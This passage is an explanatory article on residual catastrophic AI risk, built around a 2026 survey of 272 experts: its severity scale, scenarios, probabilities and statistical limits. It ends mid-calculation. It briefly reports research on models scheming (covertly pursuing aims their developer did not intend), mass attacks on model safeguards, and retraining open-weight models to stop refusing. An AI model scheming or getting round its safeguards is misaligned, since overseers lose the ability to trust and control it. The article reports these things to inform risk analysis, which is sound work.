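# Catastrophic AI risks that remain after mitigation: dangerous capabilities, weapons, cyberattacks, power concentration, unemployment and environmental harm

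## Catastrophe, mitigation and the risk that remains

Catastrophic AI risks are ways in which artificial intelligence could contribute to harm on the largest scale, such as an epidemic that kills millions, a long power failure, or the end of democratic government in much of the world. Developers, governments and the people at risk can all take precautions, but these seldom eliminate the danger. The risk that remains is called residual risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts. Even after cost-effective precautions, they saw on average a more than 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 in each of five areas: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power concentration. On the survey's scale, a catastrophe meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths or more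 than $100 billion in losses.

### The systems and what they can do

An AI model is a program that has learned patterns from data and uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or a piece of code. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its day, which is roughly how *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term. Which models qualify changes over time, and a law needs a fixed threshold, so *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), a law on large AI developers, uses computing power instead. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the law covers a model once its training has taken more than 10²⁶ operations, a one followed by 26 zeros.

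A fixed legal threshold becomes outdated, though. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) give the example of GPT-3, a language model that cost OpenAI an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company advertised the same performance for a tenth of the price. Part of the savings comes from better algorithms, which let a later model match an older frontier model with less computing and so stay under the threshold.

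An AI agent is a system that takes actions as well as answering questions. It can create files, navigate websites and hand parts of a job to other agents, with little or no human oversight. Its mistakes can therefore take effect before anyone has checked them, unlike a chatbot's bad advice, which someone has to follow first.

Most leading companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and let customers send in requests, so they can watch for misuse and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. Anyone can then download the model, adapt it to a minority language, or run it on a private machine to keep sensitive data in-house. They can also retrain it until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall the weights after release. A hosting site can take down its copy, which will stop casual users but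 not a determined person who has found or kept another one.

As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. The leading models, working as agents, often complete software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or longer. In February, Bengio and colleagues estimated that agents could reliably do programming tasks only up to about half an hour long. AI systems also find previously unknown security flaws in software.

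### What a mitigation changes

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes four uses of the word "risk": an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. In the last sense, a 1% chance of wrong medical advice, with an average liability claim of $500,000, has an expected cost of $5,000 per consultation. This product is useful, but it can be the same for a frequent minor harm and a rare disaster. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, which retains both numbers.

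A hazard is a potential source of harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives the example of weapons of mass destruction, where the hazard is a model's relevant skill, the event is the release of a deadly agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Skill in biology also helps medical researchers, so the hazard can exist for years without an event. Probability is the chance of the event within a stated period, and severity is the size of the consequence.

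A mitigation lowers the likelihood of a harm, its severity, or both. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) use the word this way in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* and exclude arrangements that only shift a loss from one party to another. Unemployment insurance still qualifies, because it prevents a second harm by helping a household keep paying its rent. In climate policy, mitigation means only cutting emissions at the source, and everything downstream counts as adaptation. In debates about AI, the word can cover both action at the source and action downstream.

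As a hypothetical example, suppose a country faces a 10% chance, over five years, of a cyberattack that would black out its power grid and cost $150 billion. It can make the attack less likely by paying for faster repair of software flaws, make it less costly by paying for backup power, or do both.

| | Chance of the attack | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Chance of losing over $100 billion |
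|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 10% | $150 billion | $15 billion | 10% |
| Faster repairs | 4% | $150 billion | $6 billion | 4% |
| Backup power | 10% | $60 billion | $6 billion | 0% |
| Both | 4% | $60 billion | $2.4 billion | 0% |

The two measures reduce expected loss equally. But if a catastrophe is defined as a loss above $100 billion, the repairs leave a 4% chance of one, while backup power leaves none, even though it doesn't make the attack less likely. Real losses spread over a range, so backup power that reduced the typical loss to $60 billion would still leave some chance of a much larger one. Even with both measures in place, the residual risk is a 4% chance of a $60 billion blackout, which few governments would consider negligible.

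The repairs cut the probability from 10% to 4%, an absolute reduction of six percentage points and a relative reduction of 60%. If the probability had started at 1%, the same 60% reduction would have lowered it to 0.4%, a drop of only 0.6 points. Readers therefore can't tell from a relative reduction alone how much danger there was or how much remains.

Readers who get only a relative risk have to guess the absolute risks. Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, tested this on more than 1,000 visitors to the BBC's news site, who read a story about mushrooms and mild cognitive decline. One version gave the risk as 19 in 100 for people who ate few mushrooms and 9 in 100 for people who ate more. The other reported only a 50% reduction. When asked for the higher risk, readers of the second version had a median error of 11 in 100,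 while readers of the first had a median error of zero. Some gap was expected because the first group only had to remember the number, but errors that large mean that people assume very different baselines when a writer leaves the baseline out.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that a system is safe, cites work by OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. In that work, a training method reduced the risk from over 10% to under 1%. This relative reduction of more than 90% is a real achievement, but whether the remaining risk is small depends on how many tasks the model performs. At a rate of 0.5% per task, a million tasks would still produce 5,000 cases.

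According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, regulators, users and developers have to decide how much residual risk they will tolerate. *Residual risk* (2017), an entry in the glossary of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, ties the term to the emergency and recovery services that a society must maintain because its precautions will sometimes fail. Both readings assume that somebody measures the risk again after mitigation. Ziosi and colleagues describe the standard procedure as a loop in which the developer reassesses the risk and, if it is still too high, adds further measures or else halts the release or recalls the product. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model. AI companies also lack a common threshold for unacceptable risk, whereas in American aviation a federal agency sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

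The difference between absolute and relative figures also matters when measuring how much danger AI adds. Uplift is how much better people perform a task with AI than with other resources alone, such as the internet. If 10 in 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure with the internet and 15 in 100 complete it with the internet and a model (again invented figures), the uplift is five percentage points in absolute terms, or 50% in relative terms. Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions can add up over successive releases. Ten models that each add half a percentage point together add five, though each developer can truthfully describe its own contribution as slight.

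### Where a mitigation can act

Bernardi and colleagues break the path from an AI system to the damage it causes into steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. In their example, a criminal has a model write deceptive emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The first harm occurs when an employee is deceived and the criminal gets into the company's files, and the wider damage follows when a foreign state buys the files and copies a weapon.

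A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests or filter its inputs and outputs. These measures are called safeguards. A government can impose criminal penalties, liability for damage or compulsory audits on developers or users. A company at risk of attack can train its staff to spot fake emails, limit who may open sensitive files, or plant false documents among the real ones so that thieves cannot trust what they steal. Society can prepare for other dangers in similar ways, with software patches, vaccine stockpiles and unemployment insurance.

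Engineers in older industries would start by making the model itself safer. According to Ziosi and colleagues, their rule is to design the danger out of a product if possible, add guards if not, and rely on instructions to the user only as a last resort. This rule is hard to apply to AI because the protections built into models have not proved durable. One public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of commercial models, and users can often restore knowledge that a developer has tried to remove from a model. Bernardi and colleagues add that some developers release models without safeguards and that thieves may steal the weights of other models. Laws are limited in a different way, because they bind only people whom a court can identify and reach.

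That strengthens the case for protecting society directly, although the evidence for this approach is thin too. Bengio and colleagues list dozens of possible measures, from screening orders for synthetic DNA to keeping offline backups, but report little concrete research on how well they work against AI-related harms. Some, such as backups, have a long record against older threats, but it is unclear how far that record applies to AI-related harms.

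Strengthening a safeguard does not reduce a risk that it does not act on. A filter works by catching harmful requests or outputs. When a firm has a model process its invoices, the request is innocent and the output correct, so the filter does not prevent the harm to the clerk whom the firm no longer hires. It also cannot detect the environmental harm from a data centre's electricity use, because that harm is not a property of any single answer. Training a model to be perfectly obedient may produce what a would-be autocrat wants. Similarly, unemployment insurance does not slow a virus, and auditing a developer in California does not protect a hospital's unpatched server from someone using an open-weight model from abroad.

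### Sudden and accumulating harms

Some harms begin with a single event, such as an attacker shutting down a grid or somebody releasing a pathogen. Others build up from many small changes, such as job losses, emissions, or the gradual concentration of power. Disaster agencies make a similar distinction, but UNDRR's *Disaster* classes epidemics as slow-onset, along with drought and sea-level rise, because they emerge gradually. For AI risks, it is more useful to ask whether a single event starts the harm. By that test, an epidemic that follows a deliberate release is sudden, even if it takes months to spread.

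Much thinking about catastrophe focuses on sudden events. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines a catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events that is bad ...". California's SB 53 similarly requires a "catastrophic risk" to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". A million jobs lost across thousands of firms would not meet that definition, however large the economic loss.

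A wrecked power grid might cost $100 billion, and so might a fall in pay of $2,000 a year for 10 million workers over five years. The blackout has a date, a cause that investigators can look for, and repair bills. To calculate the lost pay, an economist must estimate what those workers would have earned without AI, decide whether to subtract the gains to customers and shareholders, and choose the year to stop counting. Two careful people could do all this and still disagree about whether a catastrophe had taken place.

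Disaster researchers have had the same trouble with drought for decades. The international disaster database EM-DAT fails to capture deaths from drought because they are an indirect effect that its sources overlook, according to EM-DAT's *Specific Biases*. *Documenting drought-related disasters* (Below, Grover-Kopec and Dilley, 2007) reviewed 807 drought and 76 famine entries and found inconsistent start and end dates and losses attributed to the wrong cause, mostly because droughts set in slowly, last long and cover wide areas. Small disasters also matter, because in EM-DAT's records those with low death tolls have together killed more people than those with high ones.

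*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies the point to AI, arguing that gradual harms are harder to recognise and attribute, and that they can be important even when they are hard to see. This is a reason to look for such harms, but it isn't yet evidence of their size. Kasirzadeh goes further, arguing that small disruptions could weaken institutions until a modest shock causes a collapse. Chin describes a similar but shorter chain, in which mass unemployment leads to political instability. If they are right, gradual harm can end in sudden harm, and counting only the early harm would miss most of the eventual damage.

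The tools for estimating risk do not cover both kinds equally. Nuclear engineers break an accident into component failures and estimate the probability of each, so they must be able to list the failures in advance. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) judge in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this method transfers poorly to AI systems, whose uses are open-ended. Their research agenda covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control but not job losses. Ziosi and colleagues allow that where records are sparse, as they are here, it may be necessary to ask experts for estimates.

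## A survey of 272 experts and its ranking

Saeri and colleagues asked experts for estimates of this kind, on a single scale, for 24 AI risks ranging from biased decisions to engineered weapons. The five core researchers work at MIT FutureTech, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that studies progress in computing, and at the University of Queensland in Australia. They collected answers from September to November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the project and reviewed its design but did not influence the data or their interpretation, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

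### The panel and its three rounds

Participants needed either two years' experience in a relevant job, for example at an AI laboratory, a government agency or a university, or three substantial pieces of research on AI risk or governance. Of the 272 who qualified, 228 met both conditions. The researchers invited 826 people found through conferences, publications and other experts' recommendations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Other participants signed up through a public form or came through professional networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more about the risk than their peers.

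The panel spanned 37 countries, but 79% of the 211 people who gave a region were in North America or Europe. Three were in Latin America or the Caribbean, and two were in Africa. Universities employed 102 participants, governments 12 and frontier AI companies nine, so probably only a few had direct knowledge of unreleased models. Many participants are also among the paper's 188 authors. According to an MIT Sloan press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), no author with competing interests helped design the study or analyze the results.

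In a Delphi study, the same people answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers in between. In September, participants gave their ratings and could explain them in writing. In October, they received charts of everyone's ratings and the written comments, and could revise their own ratings. In November, they received the October results and could revise their ratings again. The software filled in each person's earlier answers, so anyone who had not changed their mind could leave them as they were. All three rounds were completed by 214 people (79%).

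Participants saw an AI-written summary of the feedback and could open the individual comments. In the feedback on AI misalignment, the risk that a system acts against the aims of its developers or users, one expert expected that by 2030 frontier models could complete engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours on their own, enough for sustained cyberattacks on infrastructure. Others replied that AI systems have no goals of their own and that the scenario was implausible with current designs. Such exchanges can correct misunderstandings or introduce arguments that someone had missed, but they can also pull people towards the majority without new evidence. The researchers did not require agreement on severity and averaged the final answers.

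### Risks, levels of harm and scenarios

The list of 24 risks comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose compilers sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into categories. Each participant marked the categories they had expertise in and rated the severity of only those. As a result, 163 people rated lack of transparency in AI systems, but only 34 rated environmental harm, the fewest for any category.

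The categories overlap. Dangerous capabilities are abilities that could cause mass harm through a malicious user, a misaligned system or a malfunction. The weapons and cyberattacks category covers people who use AI to build or use weapons, from malware to pathogens. An AI system that designs a new biological agent on request falls into both, as the trade news site PPC Land points out. Power concentration includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so it overlaps with the inequality and unemployment category, which covers automated jobs, worse working conditions and workers' dependence on exploitative employers. Environmental harm includes the energy that data centres use and the materials and carbon emissions associated with AI hardware.

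For each risk, participants spread 100 points over five levels of severity. The full scale describes ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Death and injury | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
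| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, participants had to use the highest level that applied, so someone who expected a loss of $200 billion and no deaths would count it as a catastrophe. The levels do not match perfectly across kinds of harm, but they let experts on pathogens and experts on labour markets answer on the same scale. One participant, quoted by PPC Land, applied the scale to unemployment. If 200 graphic designers earning $50,000 each lose a year's work to AI, the damage is $10 million, already above the $1 million threshold for substantial harm. At the same salary, workers would have to lose 2 million years of employment to AI before the loss reached $100 billion.

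According to MIT FutureTech, participants were asked "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from a named risk between 2025 and 2030, under two scenarios. In the business as usual scenario, organisations and governments "continue their existing practices but do not implement additional AI-specific risk mitigations". In the pragmatic mitigations scenario, they "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

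In the business-as-usual scenario, companies continue to train models to refuse dangerous requests, and existing laws stay in force. The gap between the two scenarios therefore represents the benefit that experts expect from additional precautions. An expert who thinks highly of current practice could see a small gap for that reason alone.

The description of pragmatic mitigations includes no specific measure, budget or country. The researchers kept it short because they worried that a figure such as a percentage of national income would sway the answers without meaning much, even to specialists. Six experts who tested the survey while thinking aloud took the phrase to mean realistic steps in the near future. Still, one participant may have pictured compulsory audits in the United States while another pictured an international agreement, and their answers went into the same average. The researchers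 also didn't ask which mitigations would work, so when the panel expects the chance of a catastrophe to fall from 21% to 12%, a government can't tell from the answers how to achieve that.

### Mean severity and the chance of catastrophe

The researchers summarise each set of answers in two ways. One is mean severity, which multiplies each level's number by its probability and adds up the results:

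mean severity = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄ + 5 × p₅

Here p₁ is the probability of negligible harm, p₂ of minor harm, and so on up to p₅ for catastrophe. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives an example with probabilities of 20% for negligible, 30% for minor, 30% for substantial, 15% for severe and 5% for catastrophic harm. The sum is 0.20 + 0.60 + 0.90 + 0.60 + 0.25 = 2.55, about halfway between minor and substantial.

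The other summary is p₅, averaged over the experts. It can differ widely between risks with the same mean severity. Suppose an expert puts 30% on negligible, 30% on minor, 15% on substantial, 5% on severe and 20% on catastrophic. The mean is again 2.55, but a catastrophe is four times as likely as in the first example. The means match because the formula assigns the same weight to every step up the scale. Moving ten percentage points from negligible to minor raises the mean by 0.1, as does moving ten from severe to catastrophic, though the worst result is a serious injury in the first case and more than a million deaths in the second.

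The five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual are dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks (3.49), power concentration (3.47) and false information (3.44). "Competitive dynamics" is the survey's term for companies or states racing to deploy AI and releasing unsafe systems as a result. Power concentration and false information differ by only 0.03 in mean severity, but experts gave power concentration an 18.0% chance of a catastrophe and false information 12.8%.

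Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, five remained above 10%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%. The table lists those five first, followed by three prominent risks that dropped below 10%.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Absolute reduction (points) | Relative reduction | Experts in the area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
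| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 9.5 | 44% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | 43% | 84 |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 5 | 29% | 34 |
| Power concentration | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | 39% | 80 |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% to 19% | 11% | 8 at most | 42% at most | 66 |
| AI misalignment | 17% | 9% | 8 | 47% | 125 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 9.6 | 58% | 68 |
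| False information | 12.8% | 7% | 5.8 | 45% | 71 |

The 17% for environmental harm is PPC Land's figure. The table gives a range for inequality and unemployment, inferred from the other results. The survey's largest reductions were between 8 and 10 points, and this risk was not among them, so its starting value was probably no higher than 19%. The relative reductions are also approximate, because most of the mitigated values are rounded to whole numbers.

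Participants agreed that mitigation would help. Mean severity fell for all 24 risks, by between 0.36 and 0.53, or roughly half a level. The researchers compared each person's answers under the two scenarios and found that the drop in each risk was far too consistent to be chance. The survey measured what experts believe about mitigation and did not test any actual safeguard or law.

### Why a one-point gap means little

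The mitigated values for the five areas are 12%, 12%, 12%, 11% and 11%. They don't establish an order of priority, because rounding alone could produce the gap. For example, averages of 11.6% and 11.4% would appear as 12% and 11%.

Sampling error is a much bigger problem. Under business as usual, the 95% confidence interval is 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks and 12.1% to 24.8% for power concentration. Statisticians compute such intervals by drawing new panels at random from the original members thousands of times and recording how much the average varies. The intervals shrink with the square root of the number of people. If the 34 environmental experts disagreed with each other as much as the 84 weapons experts did, their interval would be about 1.6 times as wide, nearly 20 points instead of 12. Intervals for the mitigated values may be somewhat narrower because the values are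 lower, but they would have to be very narrow to separate 11% from 12%.

The areas were also rated by different groups of experts. Experts could choose more than one area, so the groups overlapped, but many who rated environmental harm did not rate weapons, and vice versa. Specialists may be unusually worried about their own subject, so part of any gap between two areas could come from who rated them. Surveying more of the same kinds of people would not remove this effect.

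The 10% line deserves some caution for the same reasons. AI misalignment missed it by about one point and could easily have been a sixth entry on the list. Saeri and colleagues note that many frameworks for managing risk, such as those for American dams, would treat a 10% chance of a catastrophe over five years, or about 2% a year, as intolerable. Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, makes the same comparison with nuclear power and aviation in MIT Sloan's release. These comparisons don't imply that a 9% or 5% chance would be acceptable.

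MIT Sloan warns against combining the five probabilities because the categories overlap. For example, an epidemic that someone started with a model's help would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how much the five overlap, which the researchers did not ask about. It would be 58%, the sum of the five probabilities, if no two catastrophes could happen together, and 46% if the five were independent. If they always occurred together, it could be as low as 12%.

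### Why competitive dynamics drops out

Competitive dynamics, which ranked second by mean severity, and false information are both missing from the list of five after mitigation. Environmental harm takes one of their places, and inequality and unemployment takes the other. Some of this change comes from switching from mean severity to the chance of a catastrophe. Environmental harm was already near the top by that second measure under business as usual, at 17%, about the same as competitive dynamics and well above false information. It ranked lower on mean severity because the experts who rated it put more of their remaining points on the milder levels.

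The rest comes from how much the experts thought mitigation would achieve. Before mitigation, they put the chance of a catastrophe at 16.6% for competitive dynamics between developers and 17% for environmental harm. They expected mitigation to cut the first by 58% and the second by only 29%.

Saeri and colleagues give three possible reasons why some risks fell further than others. Experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, or mitigations for them may already be underway. These risks may also have started higher, since a risk that starts at 21% can fall by ten points and one that starts at 8% cannot. The survey's design doesn't allow them to tell these reasons apart. But starting levels can't explain the contrast between competitive dynamics and environmental harm, because both started at the same level. They may explain more of the contrast between dangerous capabilities, down 9.5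 points, and false information, down 5.8, since the two fell by nearly the same proportion.

The wording of the scenario may also help explain the 7% figure for competitive dynamics. A race is dangerous because competitors skimp on precautions, but participants were told to assume that companies and governments make sensible efforts against AI risks. On this reading, the 7% leaves out a good part of the danger, and it offers little reassurance to anyone who doubts that companies will make those efforts while they compete.

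Peter Slattery, one of the core researchers, calls competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" (Burnham, *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*). If a company rushes out a model with poor safeguards, the harm comes later, perhaps as a cyberattack, and participants could have counted it under either competition or cyberattacks. It would therefore be a mistake to drop competitive dynamics from a list of priorities because of its 7%, since competition affects whether the mitigations that the other figures depend on happen.

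### What persists, and why

Saeri and colleagues draw on the experts' written comments to attribute much of the remaining risk to the structure of markets and politics. The largest buyers of computing pay less per unit. Companies with the best models can use them to build better ones. Commercial success also brings political influence, which can protect that success. One participant called power concentration perhaps the hardest risk to reduce, because the developers of AI are also well placed to profit from it. In that participant's view, their advantage reinforces itself, and technical measures alone can hardly undo it.

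The researchers also argue that AI might weaken the ordinary checks on governments and companies, which have always needed people to work, think and consent. Those in power have to take notice of people because workers can strike, customers can go elsewhere and citizens can vote. If AI replaces the workers, a strike harms the employer less, and the other checks could weaken in time too. Competition law and labour protections might help with this, but a filter on a model's answers does not.

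This explanation fits power concentration and inequality well. It partly fits environmental harm, because companies that expect to win a market by building data centres quickly have little reason to wait for cleaner electricity. The environmental experts simply pointed to the continuing energy demand of large models.

PPC Land says that none of the five risks is mainly a technical problem, but that description is less accurate for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. These two risks showed the largest absolute reductions of the five, and Saeri and colleagues argue that safeguards on models could in principle reduce them. To explain the risk that remains, one participant wrote that dangerous abilities appear as developers scale up their systems, which makes them hard to predict. Another expected cyberattacks by states and criminals to be a "permanent fixture". The two risks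 stay above 10% mainly because they started above 20%, while environmental harm started lower and barely moved. Stronger versions of existing safeguards may therefore help a great deal with risks like these two, but they would help much less with environmental harm if the experts are right about it.

### A separate vote on top concerns

Only people who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity, so the researchers also showed all 272 participants the full list of risks and asked them to choose up to three that most concerned them over the next five years.

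Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power concentration with 23.5% and disinformation and influence with 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of consensus reality, in which people no longer share a common set of facts, each received 21.6%. The experts did not share one overriding fear. If everyone had used all three choices and spread them evenly, each risk would have received 12.5%, and the top risk received only about twice that.

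Weapons and power concentration also ranked high in the severity ratings, which suggests that their position does not depend solely on worried specialists. Overreliance on AI, however, came eighth in this vote and twentieth by severity. The researchers mention two possible explanations and cannot choose between them. Participants may have voted for dangers they often hear about outside their own field, or they may have cared about something the severity scale captures poorly, such as the slow weakening of social ties.

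### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

Participants also rated seven kinds of actor, from developers to members of the public, on two five-point scales. Vulnerability combined an actor's exposure to AI with the damage it would suffer if the harm occurred. Responsibility combined an actor's duty to deal with the risk, its ability to do so, and how far it causes the harm.

Experts typically rated the vulnerability of AI users and affected members of the public at 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Developers mostly received 3 or 4, as they could face lawsuits, new regulation or a damaged reputation. Experts rated companies that supply computing and data the least vulnerable, typically at 2, except for environmental harm, cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities. They considered information, finance and national security the most exposed of 14 economic sectors. They were especially worried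 about the effects of weapons and dangerous capabilities on national security, and of fraud and security flaws in AI systems on finance. Hotels, farms and factories received lower ratings, mainly because they used less AI.

The responsibility ratings were nearly the reverse. Governments, regulators, standards bodies and developers of general-purpose models received 4 or 5 for almost all risks. Affected members of the public received 2 or 3. One participant objected to assigning them more responsibility because they lack the means or leverage to reduce the risks.

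Agreement was strongest at the ends of the scale. Saeri and colleagues defined consensus as at least 90% of ratings lying within a point of the median, with most experts choosing the median itself. By this standard, experts reached consensus on 81% of the cases they rated extremely vulnerable and only 14% of those they rated moderately vulnerable. Some disputes about responsibility were about values, so more data would not settle them. One participant compared developers to knife makers, who would end up selling only blunt knives if the law blamed them for stabbings. Another compared them to social media platforms, which in that participant's view deserve more blame for false stories than the people who share them. The two analogies lead to different laws, and which is better depends partly on whether a developer can block harmful uses without making the product useless.

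In other industries, too, it is normal for the people at risk not to be in charge. Passengers cannot inspect an aircraft, so they rely on engineers, manufacturers and regulators. Compulsory standards, inspections and liability give those people strong reasons to be careful. Saeri and colleagues judge that the equivalents for AI are new or missing. A developer that delays a release to test it more thoroughly bears the whole burden of the delay, while everyone benefits, including its competitors.

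The experts trusted both developers and governments, but one may not make up for the failings of the other. Participants gave governance failure, meaning rules and oversight that do not keep up with AI, a 14% chance of leading to a catastrophe under business as usual. Competition discourages companies from taking precautions and also gives them a reason to lobby for weaker rules. If the lobbying succeeds, company safeguards and public regulation could weaken at the same time, and the risk would stay closer to the 21% than to the 12%.

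## How far the survey's probabilities can be trusted

Before anyone can say whether a 12% chance of catastrophe is too high or too low, they have to know what the panel counted as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues adapted their scale from two earlier ones, by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, and by the researcher Simon Mylius. It covers ten kinds of harm. Its top two levels, slightly shortened, are these:

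| Kind of harm | 4. Severe | 5. Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Up to 1 million deaths | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence |
| Infrastructure | Several cities without power | Several countries without power, up to global collapse |
| Property damage | $100 million to $10 billion | $100 billion or more |
| Financial loss | $100 million to $10 billion | $100 billion or more |
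| Environment | Collapse of ecosystems, extinction of species | Devastation of a continent, up to global collapse |
| Toxic or malicious content | Nationwide disinformation, unrest | Civil wars, global breakdown of truth and trust |
| Differential treatment | Conditions like apartheid | Systemic oppression worldwide |
| Human and civil rights | Near-total suppression of rights, for up to millions of people | Abolition of rights, for millions across continents |
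| Democratic norms | Authoritarian takeover | Global democratic collapse, or a permanent authoritarian regime |
| Privacy | Breach affecting over 1 million people, up to widespread surveillance | Total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy |

A risk could reach the top level through any one of these kinds of harm, so the threshold that is easiest to meet can determine the rating. That may often be the financial threshold because, as Saeri and colleagues note, experts may have focused on financial harm if they found it easy to quantify. If $100 billion and a million deaths count equally, each death counts as $100,000. American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million when they weigh the cost of a safety rule, and at $10 million each, a million deaths would equal $10 trillion. The implied dollar value per person also changes between levels. The upper limit of "substantial"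 harm pairs 99 casualties with $100 million, or about $1 million each, while the upper limit of "severe" harm pairs a million deaths with $10 billion, or $10,000 each.

The label for a $100 billion loss is "economic collapse", though that is roughly 0.1% of the world's annual output. At the other extreme, Saeri and colleagues concede that permanent authoritarian rule might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They argue, fairly, that comparing 24 risks required a common scale. But nobody asked participants which row they had in mind, so one expert's 12% may refer to an engineered plague and another's to a series of costly frauds.

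### The money threshold

Saeri and colleagues first set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion. The six experts who tested the survey found that too low, since some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The researchers raised it to $100 billion but left the top of "severe" at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion falls between the two levels. One panellist asked where to put such losses. The researchers acknowledge the gap but say a sixth level would have made the survey more tiring without making it much more precise.

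The raised threshold was still ambiguous, because participants rated harm over five years and weren't told whether it had to come from one event. Some comments treat the threshold as $20 billion a year, a fifth of the $100 billion total. One says that cyberattacks involving AI already cause far more harm than that. Another says that AI-assisted scams also exceed it, and that even expensive measures probably couldn't bring them back under it within five years. A third predicts that losses from biased AI decisions will stay above it. The comments are anonymous, so one person may have written all three.

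On this reading of the threshold, the catastrophe has already begun, so the right answer is close to 100% with or without mitigation. Someone who agrees on all the facts but pictures a single $100 billion cyberattack could reasonably answer 2%.

Another panellist described a catastrophe of this sort that they thought entirely possible in a future where society flourishes. If a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each lose a year's work, the lost pay is $100 billion. Spread over five years, that is an average of 200,000 engineers out of work at a time. Their households would suffer a serious loss, but cheaper software for everyone else, or new jobs for the engineers the year after, would not reduce the total, because the scale counts only losses. The panel's 11% for inequality and unemployment therefore can't be taken as an 11% chance of social collapse.

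### Harm that AI causes and harm that involves it

Suppose, using invented figures, that scams cost $100 billion a year and that criminals use AI in a third of them, but would have carried out nine in ten of those without it. Scams involving AI would cost about $167 billion over five years, which counts as catastrophic. AI would have caused about $17 billion of that, which falls into the gap between severe and catastrophic.

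Participants noticed the ambiguity. One asked whether the survey meant absolute harm or harm relative to a world without AI, citing a formula doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate kidney function in certain patients, who then miss out on transplants, and the participant supposed that dozens to hundreds might die each year as a result. Whether the formula "causes" those deaths depends on what would happen without it. A blood test would be more accurate, but the same patients' insurance might not pay for it.

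Other panellists counted harm that AI had little to do with. One, commenting on the loss of consensus reality, cited the cost of the war in Ukraine and deaths from disagreements during the COVID-19 pandemic. By contrast, a panellist commenting on drone warfare estimated only the additional casualties due to AI. *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026) presented the results on a discussion forum, where a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk. Grilo suggested that if they hardly changed, AI might not have raised the risks at all, but only become associated with them as it spread into everything.

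That claim is too strong for engineered weapons or power concentration, where panellists describe specific things AI would make possible. It is more plausible for scams, false information and environmental harm, which were already large problems before AI. It might also partly explain why mitigation seemed to achieve so little against environmental harm, since precautions against AI can't prevent damage that would occur without AI.

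### What an average can hide

If ten of 100 experts are certain of a catastrophe and the other ninety give it a 2% chance, the mean is 0.10 × 100% + 0.90 × 2% = 11.8%, although none of them gave an estimate close to 12%. The median, the answer in the middle, is 2%.

The published results show signs of a similar pattern. Confidence intervals widen with disagreement, so a reader can work back from one to the other. For weapons and cyberattacks under business as usual, with 84 experts and an interval of 15.1% to 27.5%:

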